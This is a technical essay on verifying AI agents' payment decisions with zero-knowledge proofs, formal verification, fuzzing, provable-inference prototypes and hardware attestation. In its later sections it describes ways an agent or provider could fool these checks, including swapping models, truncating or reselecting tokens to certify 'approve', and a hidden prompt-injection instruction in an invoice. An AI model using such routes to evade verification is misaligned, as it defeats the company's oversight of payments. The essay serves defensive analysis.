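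Under the other two axioms, the processor's memory permission checks always succeed. Gunton explains that this should be true for SP1, which runs in a single mode without access restrictions. The developers made it an axiom because Lean couldn't evaluate a long loop in the specification.

Individual theorems have further conditions, and one of these conditions hid a bug. JALR is an instruction that jumps to a computed address. The specification requires setting the address's last bit to 0 before jumping, but SP1 skipped this step. The theorem for JALR assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it didn't cover the addresses where SP1 was wrong. Gunton found the error by running the standard RISC-V tests, where SP1 passed 62 of 64. The bug didn't allow forgeries, but it prevented SP1 from proving some valid programs. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

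Alex Hicks of the Ethereum Foundation then used an AI agent to examine all the theorems and found mistakes of two other kinds. One theorem, about an instruction that compares a register with a constant, contained a typing error that made it assume the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof although it established nothing about SP1. After someone fixed the error, the constraints turned out to be correct. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte.

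The announcement claimed proofs for 62 instructions. Gunton counts 51 that have complete and correct ones.

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one theorem with contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and related instructions | 10 | 7 | JALR covers only some addresses; two instructions have no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | six proofs are unfinished, four of them with the wrong specification; one instruction has no theorem |

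The theorems also don't cover how the instructions fit together into one run. Succinct disclosed in its announcement that it assumed consistent memory, correct lookup tables and a sound link between the tables for different instructions. Still, 51 complete proofs are far stronger evidence about those instructions than any number of passed tests. The examination mainly shows that somebody has to read the theorems as critically as auditors read code.

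### Proofs written with AI models

Formal proofs used to take so much work that few teams attempted them. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Anthropic's AI model to formalise VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. VEIL relied on about thirty pages of arguments that no outside reviewer had checked. Formalising them took one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper, whereas formalising a proof commonly takes ten times as long. The formalisation showed that one protocol hid its secrets almost perfectly, not perfectly as the paper had claimed.

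Claude's mistakes in the definitions were more dangerous, because Lean cannot check whether a definition matches its intended meaning. For example, Claude defined cheating provers that remembered less than a real attacker would. A theorem about such provers can be true without ruling out real attacks. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and leave only the proofs to the model.

Axiom, the company behind OpenVM, used AI agents to prove in Lean that its circuits for the hash functions Keccak and SHA-256 have no missing constraints. According to Sun, a tool translated the constraints directly from the production code, and people compared the definitions of the hash functions with the published standards. An automatic comparison would fail if the agents changed the theorem. Hash functions suit this approach because they have exact public definitions, whereas a company's payment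 policy usually has none until somebody writes one.

Both accounts come from the companies that make the systems. Anyone can check the AI models' proofs by running the kernel on them, but readers still have to trust or inspect the definitions.

### What remains outside the theorem

A specification can be wrong in ways that no proof reveals. Even with a complete and correct Lean proof, SP1 would have certified Trail of Bits' circuit with zero gates, because the error was in Google's program, which specified what counted as an efficient circuit.

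The theorem also has to describe the code that runs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero from Rust into Lean. Their method doesn't cover code marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes its usual protections, and Google's program used such code to load the secret circuit. When the tools could not translate a function, Klaus and colleagues sometimes rewrote it in a simpler form. The proof then applies to the simpler version, and someone still has to show that it matches the original. Other researchers have found cases where one of the translation tools changed the code's meaning.

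Gunton points out that the SP1 proofs don't record which version of SP1 the constraints came from. If the developers later change a constraint, the old theorem remains true but no longer describes the product. He recommends repeating the extraction and the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.

A compiler also translates the source code into the program that the zkVM runs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats compiler errors as a threat to zkVM guarantees. If the compiler mistranslates the invoice policy, the zkVM produces a valid proof that the mistranslated program was executed correctly.

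Machine-checked proofs also still depend on cryptographic assumptions. Lean can check that a soundness bound follows from a hardness assumption, but not that the assumption is true. If a team had formalised FRI before 2025 with the original proximity gap conjecture as an axiom, which turned out to be false, the kernel would have accepted the resulting security level. The proof would have been worthless, because any statement can be proved from a false axiom. Anyone who relies on a machine-checked bound should ask for the list of axioms as well as the number of bits of security.

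Kolozyan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing efforts across the field mostly prove that the constraints of separate components are sound, and that these efforts depend on translation and modelling that people have to trust. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project brings several teams together to connect these pieces, and aims to have bug-free zkVMs by 2027.

### Comparing zkVMs with each other

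Fuzzing is a less laborious way to search for errors. A fuzzer generates many unusual programs and looks for strange behaviour. In *Introducing zkvmBlast*, Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026) run each program on several zkVMs and on Spike, a trusted simulator of a RISC-V processor. If the results differ, at least one system is probably wrong. This technique, called differential fuzzing, needs no formal theorem, because the simulator supplies the expected answer.

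They found seven new bugs in SP1, OpenVM and another zkVM, Pico. Three of them stop honest provers from proving valid programs. For example, RISC-V has a register that always contains 0, and the processor discards anything a program writes to it. If a program added 7 and 3 and sent the result there, SP1 and Pico couldn't prove the run, because one part of the circuit required the result to be 10 and another required it to be 0. An agent whose policy program contained such an instruction could fail to get a certificate for a valid invoice. On a blockchain that requires proofs, an attacker could use such a bug to stop everyone's transactions.

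The other four bugs concern programs that read data or instructions from misaligned addresses. The zkVMs ran these programs incorrectly, but either proving or verification then failed. In one case, OpenVM reported a completed proof that its own verifier then rejected. None of the seven bugs allowed a false certificate.

Comparing honest runs can't reveal a missing constraint, since an honest prover gets the right answer with or without it. zkvmBlast therefore also simulates dishonest provers, using a method from *Arguzz*. It changes one value, such as the result of an addition, while the prover is building its witness, then gives the finished proof to an unmodified verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof with public results that differ from the honest run's, a constraint is missing. Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore used this method to reproduce a known RISC Zero bug that let a prover forge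 the values a program read from memory. RISC Zero fixed the bug in version 3.0.5.

Random changes to a witness with millions of entries rarely affect the values that would reveal a bug. Wen and colleagues' fuzzer, BEAK, uses the RISC-V specification and the structure of proof systems to choose where to make changes. It looks for 60 kinds of risky situation, such as division by zero or a number that crosses the boundary between two bytes. Of 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, BEAK found 25 and Arguzz found 5. BEAK also found 14 new bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Because BEAK missed 12 of the known bugs, a clean result is only moderate evidence that a zkVM has no missing constraints.

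## Prototypes that prove parts of an agent's work

If the company's agent uses a language model to read invoices and recommend payments, a policy certificate doesn't show which model made the recommendation. The model's provider may have used a cheaper model than the approved one, or an intruder may have changed the reply. Several research prototypes are designed to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. The strongest of these proofs apply only to a simplified version of the model, and the designs that need the least computation leave a much larger chance of error than the proof systems described so far.

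### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* names researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare as collaborators. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and then sends a proof with each reply. The statement consists of the commitment, the prompt and the reply, and the witness includes the weights, which the proof keeps hidden.

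FlashProve is a hash-based system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a rival system, describes FlashProve as using Reed–Solomon tables, Merkle trees and zero-knowledge proximity tests over a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights. In such a model, each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, so the prover has to work with only about 17 billion weights per token.

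The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with 24 CPU cores. Help Net Security reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

At 110 tokens per second, one request needs about nine seconds of GPU time. But the prover processes requests in batches of 24, and Solberg lists 223 seconds per batch. The payment system would therefore wait almost four minutes for a certificate. If the system gives the agent that long to answer, an attacker who computes 10¹² hashes per second can make about 2⁴⁸ forgery attempts, compared with 2⁴⁶ in one minute.

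Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a complete request may be lower.

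Earlier systems were much slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reported that the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. That is more than 5,000 times as long per token. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

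Neither Help Net Security nor Ticong gives a soundness error for FlashProve. A company that wants to rely on FlashProve needs that number and the parameters behind it. A field of 2⁶⁴ elements is too small for the challenges, so they would have to come from an extension field. As with other hash-based certificates, the soundness bound would also depend on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a random function.

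### Two verifiers and one theorem

Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so the release includes a second verifier in C++ for everyday use. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

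This agreement is weaker evidence than the theorem, because tests with honest proofs don't reveal a missing check. A payment system could reduce the risk by using only the C++ verifier for small payments and both the C++ and Lean verifiers for large ones.

Help Net Security reports the team's warning that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not describe the same system. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code, and the release includes a visualiser to help. No part of the prover has been formally verified. That doesn't weaken soundness, which has to hold against every prover, including a malicious one, but a faulty prover could reveal the weights or fail to produce proofs for honest replies. According to Infobae, the time the prover takes might also reveal something about the weights, and the prototype doesn't prevent this.

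### The model in the statement

FlashProve proves a claim about an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, whereas ordinary AI servers use floating-point numbers. They round these numbers after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, for example, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down twice. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server may change the order when it processes several requests together. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

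The proof also assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but most chat services choose at random among likely tokens.

Ticong reports that when the researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is unsurprising given FlashProve's own measurements, which Solberg cites. The integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching throughout.

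The failed matches mean that a provider can't simply add FlashProve to its existing service, though they don't suggest that anyone substituted another model. If the payment system required an exact match, it would have rejected all 192 honest replies. The provider would have to run the integer model for its customers, who would have to accept any loss of quality. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers did not test how well the integer model performs on standard tasks.

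By default, a proof covers only the one token that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens of text. This could be enough for the invoice if the whole prompt fits in the window and the agent asks the model for a one-word answer, such as "approve" or "reject". For longer replies, FlashProve can check every token with no measurable overhead. But this option uses a looser rule, which also accepts tokens other than the one the model ranks highest, within limits that the user sets.

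Under the looser rule, the certificate shows that the reply scores well enough under the committed model, but, as Ticong points out, it doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the model scores "reject" slightly higher than "approve", a rule that tolerates second choices could accept either answer, and the agent could choose between them. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as valid, so an agent could cut "approve once the supplier confirms its new bank details" to "approve".

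A proof that only compares outputs would be narrower still. It might show that a reply agrees with a stored reference answer in enough places. The circuit would be small because it wouldn't have to contain the model, but the proof wouldn't establish which program wrote either text.

Customers also need to get the commitment from someone they trust. If the provider supplies it and nobody else vouches for it, the provider can commit to a cheaper model and produce a valid proof that the cheaper model answered. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. The public code is an unmaintained research project, and Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

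### A whole reply with a published error bound

Sable, a system by Solberg of MoonMath.ai, proves a complete reply. The proof covers every token, where the model stopped, and any random choices, which must follow from a seed that the provider can't choose. Solberg tested it on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. On one GPU, the prover took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents, which would hardly matter for an invoice of 8,400 pounds.

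Solberg gives the soundness error of each step. The largest errors, with two smaller ones for comparison, are as follows.

| Step | Error per try | Grinding bits | Resulting bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 spot-check queries at rate 1/2 | 2⁻⁷³·⁴ | 30 | 103.4 |
| Looking up values in a table | 2⁻⁹²·⁹ | 11 | 103.9 |
| One round of sum-check | 2⁻¹¹⁹·⁷ | none | 119.7 |
| Folding, per fold | 2⁻¹⁶³·⁶ | none | 163.6 |

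The spot checks are the weakest step. Sable relies on the proven threshold just below the Johnson bound, where each query adds 0.48 bits of security. If Solberg had assumed the capacity conjecture, which has been refuted, he could have claimed the same security with 74 queries. The table implies that an attacker who makes 2⁶⁴ hash queries has at most about a 2⁻³⁹ chance of forgery, or one in 700 billion.

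The second row concerns a problem that arises only in very large computations. A model applies functions such as the exponential, which are awkward to express as polynomials. Sable therefore puts their values in a table, and the prover shows that every value it used is in it. The check compares how often each value occurs, but it counts modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion. If a false value occurred exactly p times, its count would be 0 and the check would miss it. A proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so such a forgery would be possible. Sable prevents it by counting separately in groups of at most 2³⁰ lookups.

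Ordinary sums can cause a similar problem. The relations in Sable must hold for whole numbers, but the proof system checks them only modulo p. Solberg therefore proves a limit on the size of every relation. When one limit was missing during development, a random search found false values that satisfied the equations. Sable now enforces that limit, and its tests include these forgeries.

The bound depends on more than the usual assumption about the hash function. Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers Sable's exact combination of tables of different lengths, double folds and a threshold near the Johnson bound. The argument combines several known theorems, and nobody has checked it by machine. The folding step has about 60 bits to spare, so a small error in that argument would probably not change the result. The theorem also assumes that the committed weights lie in the allowed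 range, which the proof doesn't test. Anyone can check this for published weights, but a provider with secret weights would have to prove it once for each model, and Sable has no such proof yet.

Sable doesn't hide the weights either. Every proof reveals up to 612 entries from each table of encoded weights, and the longest tables have 2²⁴ entries. After about 19,000 proofs, an observer would have seen half of such a table. Since the encoding has rate 1/2, half the entries are enough to compute the polynomial and recover the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

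With this restriction, an auditor who has the public weights and a suitable GPU may not need the proof. The auditor can rerun the integer model and compare the reply bit for bit, which takes about a fiftieth of the work of proving it. The proof is more useful when many parties without such a GPU want to check the reply. Each can verify the proof on one CPU core in about 19 seconds, after downloading 135 mebibytes.

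The integer model is also slightly less accurate than the original model. On a test text, its top choice matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. It answered 81.8 per cent of questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original.

### Checking a sample of the computation

Checking only part of the computation takes much less work. The provider records the model's intermediate values, called the trace, and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The verifier then requests a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input and checks that they are consistent. One such protocol reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds in exchange for a larger soundness error.

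If 1 per cent of the entries are bad and each check picks an entry at random, the chance that t checks miss every bad entry is 0.99ᵗ. For 100 checks this is 0.37, and for 460 checks it is about 0.01. Unlike a Reed–Solomon table, an ordinary trace doesn't spread a small change over most of its entries. If a cheating provider needs only one bad entry among a million, 460 random checks have a 99.95 per cent chance of missing it.

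The protocol therefore has to assume that neural networks which behave differently also have traces that differ in many places. Under this assumption, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model has to falsify much of the trace. Experiments on particular models can support the assumption, but it doesn't follow from the hardness of a mathematical problem. It is most plausible when the provider replaces the whole model. The protocol gives less protection against someone who runs the right model and then looks for the smallest change that turns "reject" into "approve". Starting every path at the output helps detect a change in the last step, but a path can miss a change further back because it leaves thousands of values unvisited.

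An error of 0.01 is also far too large for a certificate, because grinding would take only about a hundred tries. A live verifier can prevent grinding by choosing the positions to check after the provider has committed to the trace. Even then, sampling works best against persistent cheating. A provider that replaces the model in every request will soon fail a check, but a thief who needs only one fraudulent payment may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing.

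*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, combines sampling with a zero-knowledge proof. It aims to let providers keep using floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. Song criticises integer models because they can differ from the model that customers use. If this difference sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, the failure can reveal something about the model's hidden values.

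FlashProve-Next lets the provider run its usual software and record the trace. The proof later recomputes randomly chosen pieces and checks that the recorded results lie within the expected rounding error. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly computed pieces.

The stated error is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ for an attacker with 2⁶⁴ hash queries, which is similar to Sable's, but it applies to a much weaker guarantee. By default, the proof only has to catch replies in which at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, or at least half of the tokens are bad. Song states that a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass.

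| Bad fraction the proof must catch | Samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 315 |
| 30 per cent | 615 |
| 20 per cent | 981 |
| 10 per cent | 2,073 |

The samples come from three separate groups, and the proving work grows roughly in proportion to their number. With 105 samples per group, the chance of missing the errors in a group that is half bad is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per try, so the chance of at least one miss in 2⁶⁴ tries is about 2⁻⁴¹. If only 1 per cent of a group were bad, keeping the same chance of a miss would take about 21,700 samples across the three groups.

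Even that would not protect the invoice, where changing a single token can turn a refusal into a payment. Song says FlashProve-Next isn't designed to stop small changes to the output. Another excluded attack sets the values for an earlier part of the text to zero from some layer of the model onwards. In a model with 80 layers, doing this above the sixth would save 92 per cent of the work on that part, while only about 4 per cent of the computation might count as bad in the proof. Song considers this attack exotic because its only purpose is to deceive the proof system. Excluding it may be reasonable when the worry is a provider trying to save money, but not when it is a thief, who may well want to deceive the proof system.

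The measured results are still early. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time and was 8 mebibytes long. It used a mode in which an outside source supplies randomness and the soundness error is 2⁻²⁰. Song has machine-checked much of the soundness argument in Lean but has not yet shown that this faster version is zero-knowledge.

### Agents that use someone else's model

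Only someone with the weights can prove that a secret model produced a reply. An agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't have them, so its operator can't use FlashProve unless the provider takes part. The agent may also look up a supplier on a website, query the company's database and run its own code. A different party controls each step, and each step needs a different kind of evidence.

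VET, a framework for agents that run on other people's servers, therefore lets different parts of an agent use different types of proof. Each agent has an identity document that describes its parts and names the type of proof required for each. Succinct proofs suit code that the operator can run inside a proof system. For a call to a secret model, VET can use a web proof, in which a notary helps set up the encrypted connection and confirms that a particular server sent the reply. The agent can keep its password for the service hidden from the verifier. VET's developers found that calls with web proofs usually took less than three times as long as ordinary calls.

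A web proof stops the agent from inventing a reply, but the provider could still have used another model. The payment system also has to trust the notary not to conspire with the agent. The soundness of any cryptography inside the web proof doesn't measure either risk.

Proofs of authorisation, such as the one by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, leave out the model, so their validity doesn't depend on how the agent made its decision. Because they involve only a few signatures, hashes and comparisons, they need far smaller circuits than an inference proof.

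### Trusting the hardware

Hardware attestation relies on a chip to report what software is running. When a protected server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and signs them with a secret key whose origin the manufacturer certifies. The payment system checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. The model doesn't have to be translated into polynomials, so it can keep its floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long prompts.

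This approach is already in commercial use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a Google service that gives a server credentials only after checking its attestation. Anthropic uses the term confidential inference for a related set of tools, which process encrypted data and show that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read it. These tools are mainly meant to protect model weights and customers' data. A payment system also needs a guarantee that ties the attested software to one prompt and one reply.

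Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, the built-in software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Song also objects that attestation works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's AI chips (TPUs). But the Google service that noze describes uses TPUs, so this limitation doesn't apply to every form of attestation.

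An attestation has no soundness error comparable to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because no theorem gives the probability that someone has extracted a key from the chip. Its reliability depends on the manufacturer's record and on how quickly the manufacturer replaces compromised keys. Someone who steals a key can sign any number of false reports, just as someone who has the secret from a trusted setup can forge any number of proofs. An inference proof avoids the risk of a stolen chip key, but it takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model and relies on far more new code, which might contain errors.

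### What each design would certify about the invoice

Suppose the agent sends the text of the invoice to a model, gets the answer "approve" and asks the payment system to pay 8,400 pounds. Each design covers a different part of this process.

| Design | What it would certify | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Policy certificate | the amount, supplier and two signatures satisfy the policy | the written policy, its compiler and the data |
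| Proof of authorisation | this agent may make this request, once | the agent's reasons for making it |
| FlashProve | the integer model's next token after this prompt is "approve" | the source of the commitment and the C++ verifier |
| Sable | the integer model produced this whole reply | the same, with Sable's own verifier |
| FlashProve-Next | less than half of the computation and of the tokens are bad | that the decisive token is not among them |
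| Web proof | the provider's server sent this reply | the provider and the notary |
| Hardware attestation | approved software was running on the server | the chip maker and the software |

None of these designs shows that the supplier delivered the goods or that the payment system sent the money to the right account.

An inference proof doesn't protect against prompt injection either. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the right model may follow it, and FlashProve or Sable would correctly certify the answer "approve". The policy certificate protects better because the hidden instruction can't supply a missing manager's signature or make 84,000 less than 10,000.

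Inference proofs matter when the policy depends on a model's judgement. The company might require a specific fraud-detection model to classify every invoice as low-risk before payment. The agent would then need a proof that this model classified the invoice as low-risk. The statement in the inference proof would have to contain the same invoice hash as the policy certificate. Otherwise, the agent could run the model on a harmless invoice and attach the resulting proof to a fraudulent invoice.

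## From an error bound to a degree of trust

A certificate's error bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ limits only how often a cheating agent can get a false proof accepted by chance. The probability that an accepted invoice breaks the company's policy can easily be more than 10²⁰ times higher than that bound, because it also depends on how many bad invoices agents submit and on flaws in software, policy and operations that the bound doesn't cover.

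### The probability that an accepted invoice is bad

Let p be the share of submitted invoices that violate the policy, and let a be the probability that a violating invoice gets through. Suppose the payment system accepts every compliant invoice. Of all submitted invoices, a share p · a is violating and accepted, and a share 1 − p is compliant and accepted. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted invoice violates the policy is

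p · a / (p · a + 1 − p).

If p = 0.01 and cryptography is the only weakness, with a = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the result is about 8 × 10⁻³³. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the attacker has a usable flaw, such as a missing constraint, that lets any false claim pass, then a is about 0.001. With the same p, the formula gives 0.00001/0.99001, or about 1 in 100,000. The 1-in-1,000 chance is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. If the company then reduces the cryptographic error from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸, the result changes only in the 33rd decimal place.

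The share of bad invoices matters much more. With the same certificate and the same assumed flaw, the formula gives the following results.

| Submitted invoices that violate the policy | Accepted invoices that violate it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 11 |

The formula also assumes that p stays the same whether or not an attacker has found a flaw, but an attacker who finds one will use it. If half of all submitted invoices were fraudulent whenever an attacker had found a flaw, and 1 in 100 otherwise, about 1 in 2,000 accepted invoices would be fraudulent.

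Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. If a report calculates that a catastrophe X has a chance of one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument A is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They think a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too optimistic. They cite an estimate suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

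An attacker makes this problem worse by looking for mistakes in a verifier and exploiting them, whereas an astronomer's mistake doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. For a certificate, P(X | not A) can therefore be close to 1 once the attacker knows the flaw.

The assumed 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a flaw exists multiplied by the chance that an attacker finds it before someone fixes it, for example 1 in 10 times 1 in 100. The second factor may be rising. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reports that a researcher found the four-year-old Orchard flaw one day after Anthropic released the AI model he used. He then wrote a complete exploit with the model's help and tested it on a private network.

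### What makes each kind of failure more likely

In a live exchange, the risk grows with the number of attempts, which the payment system can limit by blocking agents that fail.

For certificates, the T · ε bound on the risk grows with the attacker's total computation, regardless of how many certificates the company receives. The table shows the bound for an attacker who hashes for a year.

| Bits of security | 10¹² hashes per second | 10¹⁸ hashes per second |
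|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 38,000 | no protection |
| 100 | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| 128 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 11 trillion |

Against the weaker attacker, the cryptographic risk even at 80 bits adds less than 3 per cent to the assumed 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. Against the stronger one, 80 bits would be the weakest part of the system, but at 100 bits the increase would again be less than 3 per cent. Extra bits are useful until the cryptographic risk is well below the other risks. After that, they mainly provide a margin in case someone finds a faster attack or refutes a conjecture. For the sampling protocols with a stated error of 1 in 100, that error is larger than the assumed chance of a flaw, so reducing it helps.

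The chance that an attacker has a usable flaw depends on how many skilled people search the code, what tools they have, how much money they could steal and how often the developers change the code. It doesn't grow with the number of attempts or with hashing power.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose agents submit 10,000 invoices a year, of which 100 violate the policy. If each bad invoice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being accepted, the company should expect 0.1 bad payments a year. If the failures are independent, the company has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one bad payment and will almost never make more than two. If they all come from one flaw, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no bad invoice is accepted and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 100 are. The average is the same, but in the second case the company faces a small chance of losing all the money the payment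 system can access.

Correlated failures also make a clean record less informative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 75 per cent confident that a safety program fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The paper calculates how confident the assessor can become, after a run of tests without failures, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can justify less confidence than one who assumes they are. For the payment system, a year of correctly handled honest invoices gives even less information about forgery, because honest provers don't exploit missing constraints. An attacker may also be waiting for a larger payment.

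Running the same verifier twice on one certificate doesn't help, because the company gets the same answer both times. If it demands two fresh proofs from the same system, the agent has to defeat the cryptography twice, but it can exploit the same flaw in the circuit both times.

A second, independently built proof system can greatly reduce the risk. If each system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an exploitable flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that an attacker can exploit both is 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw that affects both systems, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from what the systems share.

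Proof systems built by separate teams may not fail independently. SP1 and other zkVMs use the same library, Plonky3, and the six codebases in which OtterSec (2026) broke soundness all contained the same type of mistake. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warns that an attacker could also find a bug in one system and keep it secret until a bug is found in the other. He proposes combining three different kinds of check: a succinct proof, protected hardware, and a challenge procedure in which anyone can dispute a result. If both the proof and the hardware approve a result, it becomes final immediately. If only one approves, the result becomes final after seven days, and only if the challenge procedure clearly supports it.

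Under this rule, the payment system would pay the invoice immediately if the agent sent both a policy certificate and a hardware attestation that the policy program accepted the invoice. If the agent sent only one, the supplier would wait a week. Delaying payment instead of rejecting the invoice also makes the stricter rule tolerable for honest agents. If each system fails to certify 1 compliant invoice in 200, about 1 in 100 will lack one of the two, and the company would not want to reject all of these.

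The software that checks the two proofs can also contain a flaw. *Multi-Verifiers as a Hedge Against Validating Bridge Implementation Vulnerabilities* therefore suggests using several verifiers as well as several proof mechanisms.

### Letting people overrule the verifier

Managers who can overrule the verifier protect against its flaws but can also make mistakes or cheat. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates this trade-off for blockchain systems in which a council can overrule the proof system. He assumes each council member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being "broken", meaning that the member would both approve wrong results and fail to approve right ones.

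Suppose six of eight members must agree to overrule a proof. The council can't correct a faulty proof system if at least three members are broken, which has a probability of 3.8 per cent. It can force a wrong result on its own if at least six are broken, which has a probability of 0.0023 per cent. If q is the chance that the proof system fails, the chance that the whole arrangement fails is about

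0.038 · q + 0.000023.

For q = 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 16,000, so the council makes the system about 16 times safer. If q is below about 1 in 41,000, the council makes the system less safe, because the members are then more likely to fail than the proofs.

Buterin acknowledges that members may not be independent, since someone could bribe, threaten or hack several of them in the same way. In a company, one convincing email from someone posing as the finance director could mislead six managers. It is safer to give members a power that can only slow things down, and he suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks. If a manager can put a payment on hold but can't approve it, a dishonest manager can delay payments to suppliers but can't use this power to steal money.

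### Noticing that the proof system has failed

A company needs to know when to use such a power. *Protecting ZK-based Rollups against Invalid Proposals that Pass Verification* proposes an automatic alarm. If an attacker gets a false result accepted, an honest party can prove the correct result for the same data. The verifier then has two contradictory proofs that both pass verification. This can happen only if the proof system is unsound, so the rollup can enter a safe mode. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a guide to the maturity of blockchain systems, cites Polygon zkEVM as an example of a system with this kind of emergency mode.

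The alarm works for claims with one correct answer, such as the company's total payments for the month. It doesn't work for the claim that the agent knows two managers' signatures, because an honest party can't prove that the managers never signed. Instead, the payment system could message both managers after each payment so they can object if they don't recognise the invoice.

### A failure budget

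A failure budget lists the ways a payment the company would refuse could still go through, and adds up their probabilities:

total risk ≤ ε_crypto + ε_implementation + ε_compiler + ε_policy + ε_deployment.

This is the union bound again, so the failures need not be independent. Each term must refer to the same period and the same kind of attacker.

*Proof of Execution*, by Rhodes and Kang (2026), includes some of these practical terms in a security theorem. Their system uses signatures and hashes instead of succinct proofs. A gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action, a separate component carries out allowed actions, and a recorder keeps a signed log. A validator then checks that the log, the agent's permissions and the recorded inputs fit together. The theorem bounds the chance that an attacker produces a record that passes this check even though, for example, the agent did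 something without permission. In simplified form, the bound is

signature forgery + hash collision + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

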